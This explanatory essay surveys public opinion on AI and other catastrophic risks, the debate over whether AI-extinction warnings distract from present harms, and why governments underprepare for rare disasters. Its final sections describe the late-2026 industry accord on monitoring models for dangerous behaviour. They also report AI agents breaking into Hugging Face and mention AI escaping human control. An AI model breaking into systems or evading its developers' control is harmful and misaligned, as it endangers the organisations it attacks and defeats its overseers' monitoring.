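In 2022, 78% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans told Pew that climate change was a major threat to the country, a gap of 55 points. The partisan gaps on AI are much smaller. The table begins with a June 2025 survey from Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). The later figures come from YouGov (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center, an AP-NORC poll in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, and an ABC/Post/Ipsos poll in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The rows from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) compare the two sides' 2024 voters in Public First's survey.

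| Date | View of AI | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about its growing use (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
| May–June 2026 | Advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% |
| June–July 2026 | The government has done too little to regulate it (Annenberg) | 80% | 58% |
| September 2026 | Developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% |
| September 2026 | Will almost certainly destroy humanity (Public First) | 17% | 17% |
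| September 2026 | At least a moderate risk of destroying humanity (Public First) | 72% | 61% |
| September 2026 | Development should pause (Public First) | 58% | 44% |
| October 2026 | High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | 40% | 24% |

The only answer that equal shares of both sides gave was that disaster is almost certain. Headlines about bipartisan fear rely heavily on that result, but milder answers to the same question show an 11-point gap, and the October poll shows a 16-point gap on extinction. AI still worries many people on both sides. More than half of Republicans want more regulation, and six in ten Trump voters see at least a moderate risk to humanity.

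Repeated poll questions suggest that Democrats are becoming relatively more worried about AI. Republicans were the more concerned party from 2021 until Pew's 2025 survey, which found the two parties equally concerned. Between late 2023 and December 2025, the share of voters very or extremely worried about AI rose by 10 points among Democrats and 13 among liberals, compared with 7 among all voters, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

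Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* shows the clearest partisan reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were, although overall confidence had hardly changed. The presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, so the answers may partly reflect trust in the government in charge of AI. If so, the gap could reverse again after an election.

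Americans' views on climate change did not always split along party lines. In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so. In the meantime, the parties' politicians had taken opposite sides, and voters could learn from them what people like themselves were supposed to think.

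The same could happen with AI. President Trump has called warnings about it a "hoax", while Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. The October poll found that 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approve of how he has handled AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. The parties already differ more when a question connects AI to an older dispute. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans are highly concerned about AI's effects on the environment.

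But AI also has influential critics on the right. Sanders appeared at a September forum with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. Conservatives can object to AI as a threat to jobs or children without accepting any liberal argument. Among Republicans, 58% oppose a new data centre in their own community. In the Annenberg surveys, the partisan gap on regulation did not widen over the first half of 2026, going from 24 points to 22 as support for more regulation grew in both parties.

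The near-equality between the parties in 2025 has probably ended already. A split as deep as the one over climate seems less likely while so many Republicans want stricter rules, but that depends on whether Republican leaders keep disagreeing with each other.

### Why are rich countries gloomier about AI?

Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. People in the United States and Canada were the most pessimistic about whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by those in France, Britain and Germany. Nigerians were the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil.

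GZERO Media suggests that workers in rich countries fear losing office and entry-level jobs, while people in poorer countries hope for growth and new opportunities. This seems plausible, since a cheap AI tutor or medical adviser is worth more where teachers and doctors are scarce. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the five most pessimistic countries were all in North America or western Europe, even though the survey also included Japan and Singapore, which are rich.

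Nigeria's young, tech-savvy workforce is another suggested reason for its optimism about AI. But youth alone doesn't make people optimistic. In the US, 65% of people under 30 call AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Young people's expectations of how AI will affect their careers may matter more than their age. Surveys in poorer countries often miss people without internet access, who may expect to gain less from AI.

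People can be optimistic about AI and still fear it. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia in August 2024. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60% saw AI as a significant threat, compared with 71% for pandemics and 76% for climate change. About four-fifths of the respondents lived in the four emerging economies. Even if every American respondent had called AI a threat, about half of the respondents in the other four countries would have had to agree to reach 60%.

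Only 62% of Americans were worried about climate change, a smaller share than among all respondents. Support for total nuclear disarmament was 69% overall but 62% among Americans and 66% among Indians, perhaps because both countries have nuclear weapons and some citizens think the weapons protect them. The Elders campaign on all four threats, and none of these questions were about extinction, so the results reflect general concern more than how nations would rank the worst cases.

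### What films change

If culture shapes fear, films should have a visible effect on it. On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas. William Adams and colleagues polled people shortly before and after the broadcast and found almost no change in their opinions about nuclear war. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film had more effect on how much people thought and worried about nuclear war than on the defence policies they supported.

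These studies may miss part of the effect. Publicity began weeks before the broadcast, so some people could have changed their minds before the first interviews. Many Americans already feared nuclear war in 1983. A film can also matter by reaching one powerful viewer. President Reagan saw it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later, he signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles, though he had many other reasons to do so.

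The climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) may have had a similar effect. Anthony Leiserowitz found that 83% of Americans who had seen it were worried about global warming, compared with 72% of those who hadn't. But people who were already worried may have been more likely to see it. Only about a tenth of adults saw the film, so even if it caused the whole 11-point difference, it would have raised national concern by only about one point.

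There is much less research on AI films. In 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched a greater number of frightening films about armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This is also a correlation, and it concerns views on weapons policy rather than fear of extinction.

The timing suggests that films have not had a large effect on how people rank AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984 and *The Matrix* in 1999, but the share of Britons who picked AI as a likely cause of extinction was still very low in early 2022 and rose only after ChatGPT appeared and experts began to warn the public. Films may have helped people imagine the danger long before the news gave them a reason to take it seriously. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* when discussing AI, but his main worry was that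 self-driving trucks would take his job.

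## Does worry about one risk crowd out worry about another?

A new threat draws attention away from older ones but does much less to reduce people's worry about them. The best evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when people posted far less about climate change but considered it about as serious as before. Some critics argue that talk of extinction from AI similarly distracts from harms that AI already causes. Experiments with members of the public give this argument little support, but it is much harder to test for newspapers, legislatures and funders.

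### The finite pool of worry

In 1991, the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer asked people whether they would rather have two bad things happen on the same day or on different days. People tended to prefer different days. Linville and Fischer suggested that everyone has a limited capacity for coping with bad events, which runs down and then recovers.

The finite pool of worry hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so more worry about one threat should mean less about others, even if those are as dangerous as before. The psychologist Elke Weber applied it to environmental threats in 1997 and to climate change in 2006. The hypothesis is hard to refute outright, because if worry about two threats rises at once, a defender can say that people hadn't yet reached their limit.

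*Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews the early evidence. Argentine farmers who became more concerned about climate change became less concerned about politics. After the 2008 financial crisis, researchers in Britain and the United States found that concern about climate change had fallen. But a recession also makes climate policy feel less affordable, which gives someone who fears for her job a motive to doubt the science even if she is still able to worry about both.

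Worry also differs from attention, policy support and money. If a war fills the newspapers for a month, a reader may hardly think about climate change, yet still tell a pollster that it worries her very much. She can also support both military aid and a carbon tax. But front-page space and government money are limited, so whatever goes to the war is not available for climate change.

### Climate worry during the pandemic

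COVID-19 was an unusually good test because it frightened people worldwide within weeks and had little to do with the climate. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers did not change significantly on three of four questions about how serious climate change was. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

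In June 2020, after three months of lockdown, 55% of the group called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future and 33% chose COVID-19. Almost equal shares chose each as the bigger threat to the United Kingdom.

Other events could have hidden a fall in concern. Between the two surveys, Britain had large climate protests and the news covered huge wildfires in Australia. Evensen and colleagues found no sign that people who had heard about these events changed their views more than others did. A bigger limitation is that they asked how serious climate change was, which people can answer without feeling worried.

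Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, asked about worry directly in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). As COVID-19 spread, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. An earlier conference poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), describes the data as about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, from a study of six cities in China, Italy and the United States.

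In the surveys, as daily COVID-19 cases rose, people reported thinking about climate change very slightly less and worrying about it very slightly more. Social media data provide much stronger evidence that attention is limited. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook from August 2019 to December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly during the autumn wildfires and then fell again. In Britain, the share of tweets containing the word "climate" dropped by more than half.

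People who worried more about COVID-19 also worried more about climate change. Among about 5,000 Americans, each extra point of worry about the virus went with about half a point more worry about the climate, according to the statistical supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention*. Differences in general anxiety can't fully explain this, because people who worried more about the virus were no more worried about illegal immigration. Trust in scientists might explain it better, since scientists were warning about both the virus and the climate.

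War seems to have a similar effect. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed an autumn 2023 survey of 2,014 Ukrainians. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those whose lives it had affected least. Nobody had surveyed these people before the invasion, so the two groups' levels of concern may already have differed.

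The evidence is mixed on both climate concern and support for climate policy. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite one study that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and another that found a rise across several European countries. In one experiment, Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than after one about climate alone. In another, the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action.

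Overall, the tests support a finite pool of *attention* and suggest that worry about one risk reduces worry about another only slightly, if at all. Someone campaigning on climate change during a pandemic therefore probably doesn't have to persuade people again that climate change matters, but may struggle to get them to think about it.

### The charge that AI extinction is a distraction

In 2018, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. All three misclassified less than 1% of light-skinned men, but one misclassified more than a third of dark-skinned women. Researchers who study biased software, surveillance and job losses had already spent years trying to get governments to act when warnings about extinction from AI received wide news coverage in 2023.

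Many of them objected. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a ghost story that was hijacking attention from the problems regulators needed to solve. Buolamwini said the warnings shifted money and legislators' attention away from existing harms. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, made a similar case in Scientific American. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

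A House of Lords committee also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article adds that a focus on extinction reflects the worries of rich countries and can hide suffering in poorer ones.

Some critics also think the warnings help AI companies, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and attracts investors. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps. Talk of extinction would have to increase investment, and the investment would have to draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Not every company welcomed the warnings. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta,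 complained in 2023 that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges, so the distraction argument can also be useful to technology companies.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. Hoes and Gilardi published their hypotheses and methods before each experiment so that they couldn't choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

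Researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

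As intended, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
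| AI could cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| They would have a large impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing 69 hypotheses. With that many, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

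Only the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed the threshold, fits the distraction argument, and it did not recur in June with a larger sample. The June figures are compatible with a change between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4, so they make a large distraction effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They also rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if the catastrophe is human extinction. Scope insensitivity may be part of the reason. The scale also stopped at 10, which left people little room to rate one harm as a million times worse than another.

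Some readers have overstated what the experiments show. A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. Nobody seems to have published a replication as of autumn 2026.

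The experiments also tested the version of the argument that the pandemic research had already made doubtful. People could rate both kinds of harm as highly as they liked, so they did not have to choose between them. They answered after reading five short items rather than after a year of news. A survey of readers also cannot show which stories an editor dropped to make room for one about extinction, which bill a legislature never debated or which grant a foundation turned down. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes much the same view and considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulation an open question.

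### Did institutions lose interest in present harms?

Events in 2023 give some clues. President Biden's executive order on AI in October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In August, the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, a three-year grant of $1.33 million, more than twice its 2021 grant. In November, ten American foundations promised over $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms.

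The British government's AI Safety Summit, also that November, fits the critics' account better. Of its four discussions about risks, three dealt with topics close to extinction risk and one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms. That may be a good reason for the choice, but in a two-day meeting with a few sessions, one topic does displace another.

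We can't tell from any of this what would have happened without the warnings. The foundations might have given more, or they might have given nothing, because fear of extinction may have made AI prominent enough for them to fund. Many donors who fund work on extinction might never have funded research on bias, in which case their money wasn't diverted from it. A better test would compare legislatures or newspapers that took up the extinction warnings at different times and check whether their work on present harms then slowed.

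### Which warnings make people act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings about AI would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

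Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the person chose the most and the least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children and then weapons. Existential risk came last. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but the results section ranks it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

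With only three messages per theme, a single message can change a theme's average considerably. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health, and a badly worded message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average too. The scores are also relative, so the bottom theme might still move many people. Choosing a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a lot about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not as a reason for political action.

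Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience. The test did not examine any of these explanations. The first is doubtful because a project involving many laboratories failed to reproduce a well-known experiment on reminders of death. A single sentence may also be too short to make an unfamiliar danger believable.

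The researchers work for organisations that try to influence public opinion or policy on AI, and they consider extinction a real possibility. Their advice is about what to say to people, and their results are not evidence of how large the risk is. The weak response to extinction messages also doesn't show that people judged the danger to be small, because nobody asked them how likely it was.

A campaign's theme could still affect which laws pass. Trippenbach and colleagues expect campaigns about jobs and children to create demand for rules that also reduce the larger risks. A requirement to test AI systems before release might have that effect. An age limit for companion chatbots would protect children but do nothing to stop an AI from escaping human control, and a legislature that had just spent a year on the age limit might be slow to return to AI.

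## Why do governments underprepare for catastrophes that voters fear?

A government that prepares for a catastrophe pays now, while much of the benefit goes to other countries, later governments and people not yet born. If the preparations work, voters see nothing happen and have little reason to thank anyone. Politicians can therefore do too little even when they understand the danger. Governments do sometimes pay for this kind of protection, however. The United States has spent decades searching for asteroids that could hit any country.

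### Leaving the cost to others

Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good. People benefit from it whether or not they pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. If Brazil stops an outbreak that would have spread worldwide, it protects Norway too, even if Norway contributed nothing.

Suppose two countries can each run a $6 billion programme against the same hazard, and each programme reduces expected losses by $4 billion per country. The table shows each country's net gain or loss in billions of dollars.

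| | B runs a programme | B does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A runs a programme | A +2, B +2 | A −2, B +4 |
| A does nothing | A +4, B −2 | A 0, B 0 |

Whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off doing nothing, and the same is true for B. So neither runs a programme, although each would gain $2 billion if both did. Sekeris (2015) explains weak climate policy in a similar way in *Tragedy of the Climate Commons* and rejects the idea that world leaders are irrational.

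A fine of more than $2 billion for doing nothing would make running a programme the better choice for each country, whatever the other did. But there is no world government to impose such a fine, and countries can usually leave a treaty that imposes one.

The result also depends on how much of the benefit goes to the country that pays. If each programme saved its own country $7 billion, both countries would pay without a treaty. Shulman and Thornley calculated that their package of measures would be worth its cost to the United States even if benefits to foreigners were ignored. If they are right, the temptation to let others pay can't explain why the United States hasn't adopted it.

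### Future people and the next election

Future people would gain most from preventing extinction, but they can't vote, donate to a campaign or sue. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but can't overrule them.

Even people alive now can do little to punish a leader who neglects a rare event. If a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, a president who does nothing to prepare has a better than 99% chance of finishing a four-year term without one, and so does the next president. Over a century, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 18%.

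In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, though, most of the benefit went to Americans already alive, so the fact that future people can't vote is probably not the main problem. Whether a government acts may depend on what living citizens reward.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with county results in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, averaged $3.05 billion a year. Preparedness spending, such as flood control, averaged $195 million. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county that had received more spending than usual, after accounting for nationwide swings and the county's previous vote.

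An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the vote for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. More spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain.

Yet preparedness seems to have been a very good investment. A 1% increase over two election cycles went with about 0.105% less damage in the next one. The increase cost $6.7 million, and damage averaged $47 billion per cycle:

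0.105% × $47 billion ÷ $6.7 million ≈ 7.4

Each dollar therefore prevented more than $7 of damage in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra put the total at about $15 once they included later years, assuming that flood defences wear out gradually and that the money could have earned interest elsewhere.

The $15 is an average. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, governments probably fund the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would achieve less. The data are also observational, so another change in a county, such as a popular local project, could have affected both its funding and its vote. The results concern presidents, and Healy and Malhotra's estimates for senators were too imprecise to support a conclusion.

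The reason voters ignored preparedness is also unclear. Spending in the final year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, which is not what we would expect if voters forgot the earlier years. Voters also did not reward large projects or projects that a president had both started and finished. They did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that paid for shared benefits, such as clearing debris, so they may have been responding to direct payments rather than to relief in general. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness that paid them directly.

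Voters sometimes support prevention after a vivid disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, although experts had warned about the state's levees well before the hurricane. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called flood protection their top concern. The difference between the two questions exaggerates the fall but probably doesn't account for all of it.

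Applying these results to nuclear war or AI takes some guesswork because they concern natural disasters, which cause some damage in almost every American county between elections. If voters ignore preparedness for floods they have seen, they seem unlikely to reward a president for preparing for a catastrophe that never happened. But people may want different things from a government when the whole country is at risk. After the attacks of September 2001, politicians spent heavily on airport security, which passengers see every time they fly.

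### Risks that give no practice

A fishing community that takes too many fish will notice its catch shrinking and may agree on limits before the fish run out. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that rare catastrophes don't allow this kind of learning, and he calls the result the "tragedy of the uncommons". *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of his lecture, lists three causes of neglect: people can't recall an example, they grow numb to mass death, and the law does too little to deter whoever creates the risk.

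The third cause involves companies' finances as well as the courts. Suppose a company worth $500 billion wants to release a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. Paying $1 billion for a safety measure that removed the whole risk would therefore lose the company money, even though the measure would be worth ten times its cost to society. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* points out that if the damage included human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

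Lipsitch (2016) finds similar incentives in governments and other institutions, which can gain by treating unpredictable risks as smaller than they are. One suggested remedy is compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents will demand precautions. No insurer can cover extinction, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that insurance could still help if precautions against smaller AI catastrophes also make the largest ones less likely.

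The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to award extra damages when a small AI accident could easily have been a huge one. A company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. Weil accepts that this would not deter disasters that usually happen without smaller accidents first. Insurance has the same weakness, because an insurer needs past claims to set a price.

Wiener also expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more about familiar dangers. The evidence on AI is mixed, because experts rank it higher than the public does but don't always think a catastrophe is more likely. Wiener's explanation may fit how the public ranks AI risk better than how likely the public thinks a catastrophe is.

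Wiener concludes that the best argument for acting early is that people can't learn from experience, rather than that the risk is uncertain. This seems right for extinction, since nobody would survive to improve the plan. However, the voters Healy and Malhotra studied had decades of experience with floods and still didn't reward preparedness, so experience alone may not be enough. Like Baum and Barrett, Wiener warns that precautions against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

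### How risk registers miss the worst cases

Civil servants could in principle plan for events that voters and courts ignore. The British government assesses around 130 risks, according to Computer Weekly, and publishes a less detailed list called the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials estimate the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out versions of the event they consider too unlikely. If a hazard has a heavy tail, the omitted versions may account for most of the expected deaths.

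The scoring can hide further differences. In the register's 2023 edition, the highest band for deaths covers everything above 1,000. An accident that killed 1,500 people and a pandemic that killed 500,000 would get the same score for deaths, and the accident could rank higher overall if officials thought it more likely.

The UK government also underestimated how many people a new infectious disease could kill. Its 2017 risk register projected up to 100 deaths from such an outbreak, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). By January 2023, COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in the UK, a figure given in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

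Officials placed pandemics in the highest tier of security risks, and the 2017 register estimated that pandemic flu could kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people. Their mistake was to treat flu and other new diseases as separate scenarios and to assume a very low maximum death toll for the other diseases. A plan for any severe respiratory disease would have depended less on guessing the right virus.

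The Lords committee concluded that the government's method is biased against low-likelihood, high-impact risks. Hilton's *Written evidence (RSK0092)* reached a similar conclusion from interviews with twelve civil servants. One committee member had hoped to examine extreme risks from AI and other new technologies but found that officials rarely looked more than two years ahead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). A catastrophe with a 0.2% chance of occurring each year has only a 0.4% chance of occurring within two years.

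In its response, the UK Government agreed with the "spirit" of the report and accepted many of its recommendations. The Lords also noted that national security officials are an exception to the general neglect of prevention, because they already spend money in advance. One likely reason is that they have staff and budgets for it, whereas a risk that falls between departments may have nobody to argue for it.

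### Why asteroids got a programme

No asteroid impact is known to have killed large numbers of people in recorded history, yet in 1998 Congress gave NASA ten years to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide. NASA passed that target in 2011, Ben-Itzhak writes. In 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and changed its orbit. This was the first test of a method that could one day deflect an object heading for Earth.

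Asteroid defence had several political advantages. No industry profits from asteroid impacts, so none lobbied against the search. Astronomers could report the percentage of objects found, and Congress could check it against the target. NASA could also test deflection on an asteroid that threatened nobody. The programme was cheap enough for one country to fund alone. Even in 2019, after years of growth, it took less than 1% of NASA's budget.

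These advantages did not guarantee funding. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020 but provided no money for it. Dreier (2019), in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*, reports that for the next five years the search received less than $4 million a year, below the travel budget for NASA headquarters staff.

The budget grew to about $150 million by 2019, although the case for searching had hardly changed. Dreier attributes much of the growth to other interests. NASA wanted to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. A Maryland laboratory was about to finish its only planetary mission and could take on DART next. Congress began funding DART a year before NASA formally proposed it, according to Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids*. A meteor that exploded over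 a Russian city in February 2013 probably didn't cause the next large increase, because the White House had already settled its budget request.

The programme remains fragile. In 2025, NASA had found about 45% of the smaller objects, against a target of 90%, and its planetary defence office had one full-time employee, according to NASA OIG's *Assessing NASA’s Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*. A new space telescope should complete the search 10 to 12 years after its launch in 2028, roughly two decades late. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a funding shortage delayed the launch by two years and that the projected cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

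No one had decided who would act on a warning, either. In 2008, Congress told the White House to recommend an agency to take charge of deflecting an asteroid. Thirteen years later, Congress had received no answer, according to the American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission*.

Asteroid defence shows that governments can prepare for a catastrophe no voter has experienced. It also suggests that even a programme with a good argument behind it may need support from people who want it for other reasons.

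### The response to AI in late 2026

An AI company that slows down to make its systems safer bears the cost itself and may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The two countries face a similar choice. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development across the industry, which is consistent with this incentive. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. It could also hope that new rules will burden smaller competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns this way, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

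On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee would then review the results. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

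The accord is one page long and has no enforcement mechanism, although Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards in place and will "aim" to have their board committees meet. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that they also agreed to coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum.

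The accord could still do some good. If all six companies pay for similar controls, none falls behind the others by doing so, and a public deadline makes a failure easier to notice. But a company that expects a large advantage from breaking its promise risks only its reputation. The accord also does not cover developers that did not sign, including those in China.

Competition between countries makes stricter rules harder to adopt. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", but it must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials with both tasks may find it hard to recommend anything that would slow American companies.

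Some binding laws do exist. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they plan to manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion. A fine that large could change a company's decision about a safety measure, but $1 million is less than many AI companies would spend on a single training run.

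American agencies can also apply older laws. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the new task force, which is considering whether existing liability law can hold AI companies responsible for harm.

The break-ins may have prompted action on AI as Hurricane Katrina did on flood control, since the accord followed about two months later. If attention fades as it did in New Orleans, a voluntary promise seems more likely to lapse than a law or an agency with its own budget. Even in mid-2026, few American voters put AI among their top two issues, so politicians may lose little support if they let the promise lapse.

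### Where AI differs from nuclear and climate risk

Among these risks, free-riding best explains policy on climate change. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit, and nearly 200 countries have the same incentive. Far fewer countries and companies build advanced AI, and a developer that lost control of its own system would endanger its own staff and fellow citizens. It therefore has a selfish reason for caution that a coal plant's owner lacks. But developers also hope to get ahead and fear that a less careful rival will get there first, and both motives work against caution.

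Nuclear rivals feel a similar fear, but most gain little from using their weapons first if the other side can retaliate. But an AI company can earn money from a more capable system long before anyone knows whether it is safe. People in other countries might starve after a nuclear war between two states, yet they cannot vote in either one.

Future people's inability to vote also matters most for climate change, because carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet centuries from now. It matters less for AI if the danger is only years away, as the more worried forecasters think, since most of today's voters would then be among the victims. On the sceptics' longer timelines, more of the victims would be people who cannot vote today, as with climate change.

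Wiener's account fits a large nuclear war very well, since no country can practise surviving one, but it fits climate change poorly because heatwaves and failed harvests give people repeated warnings. It would fit AI less well if smaller accidents came first. The investigation that followed the Hugging Face break-in suggests that regulators are already trying to learn from one such accident, but a sudden loss of control would fit Wiener's account best.

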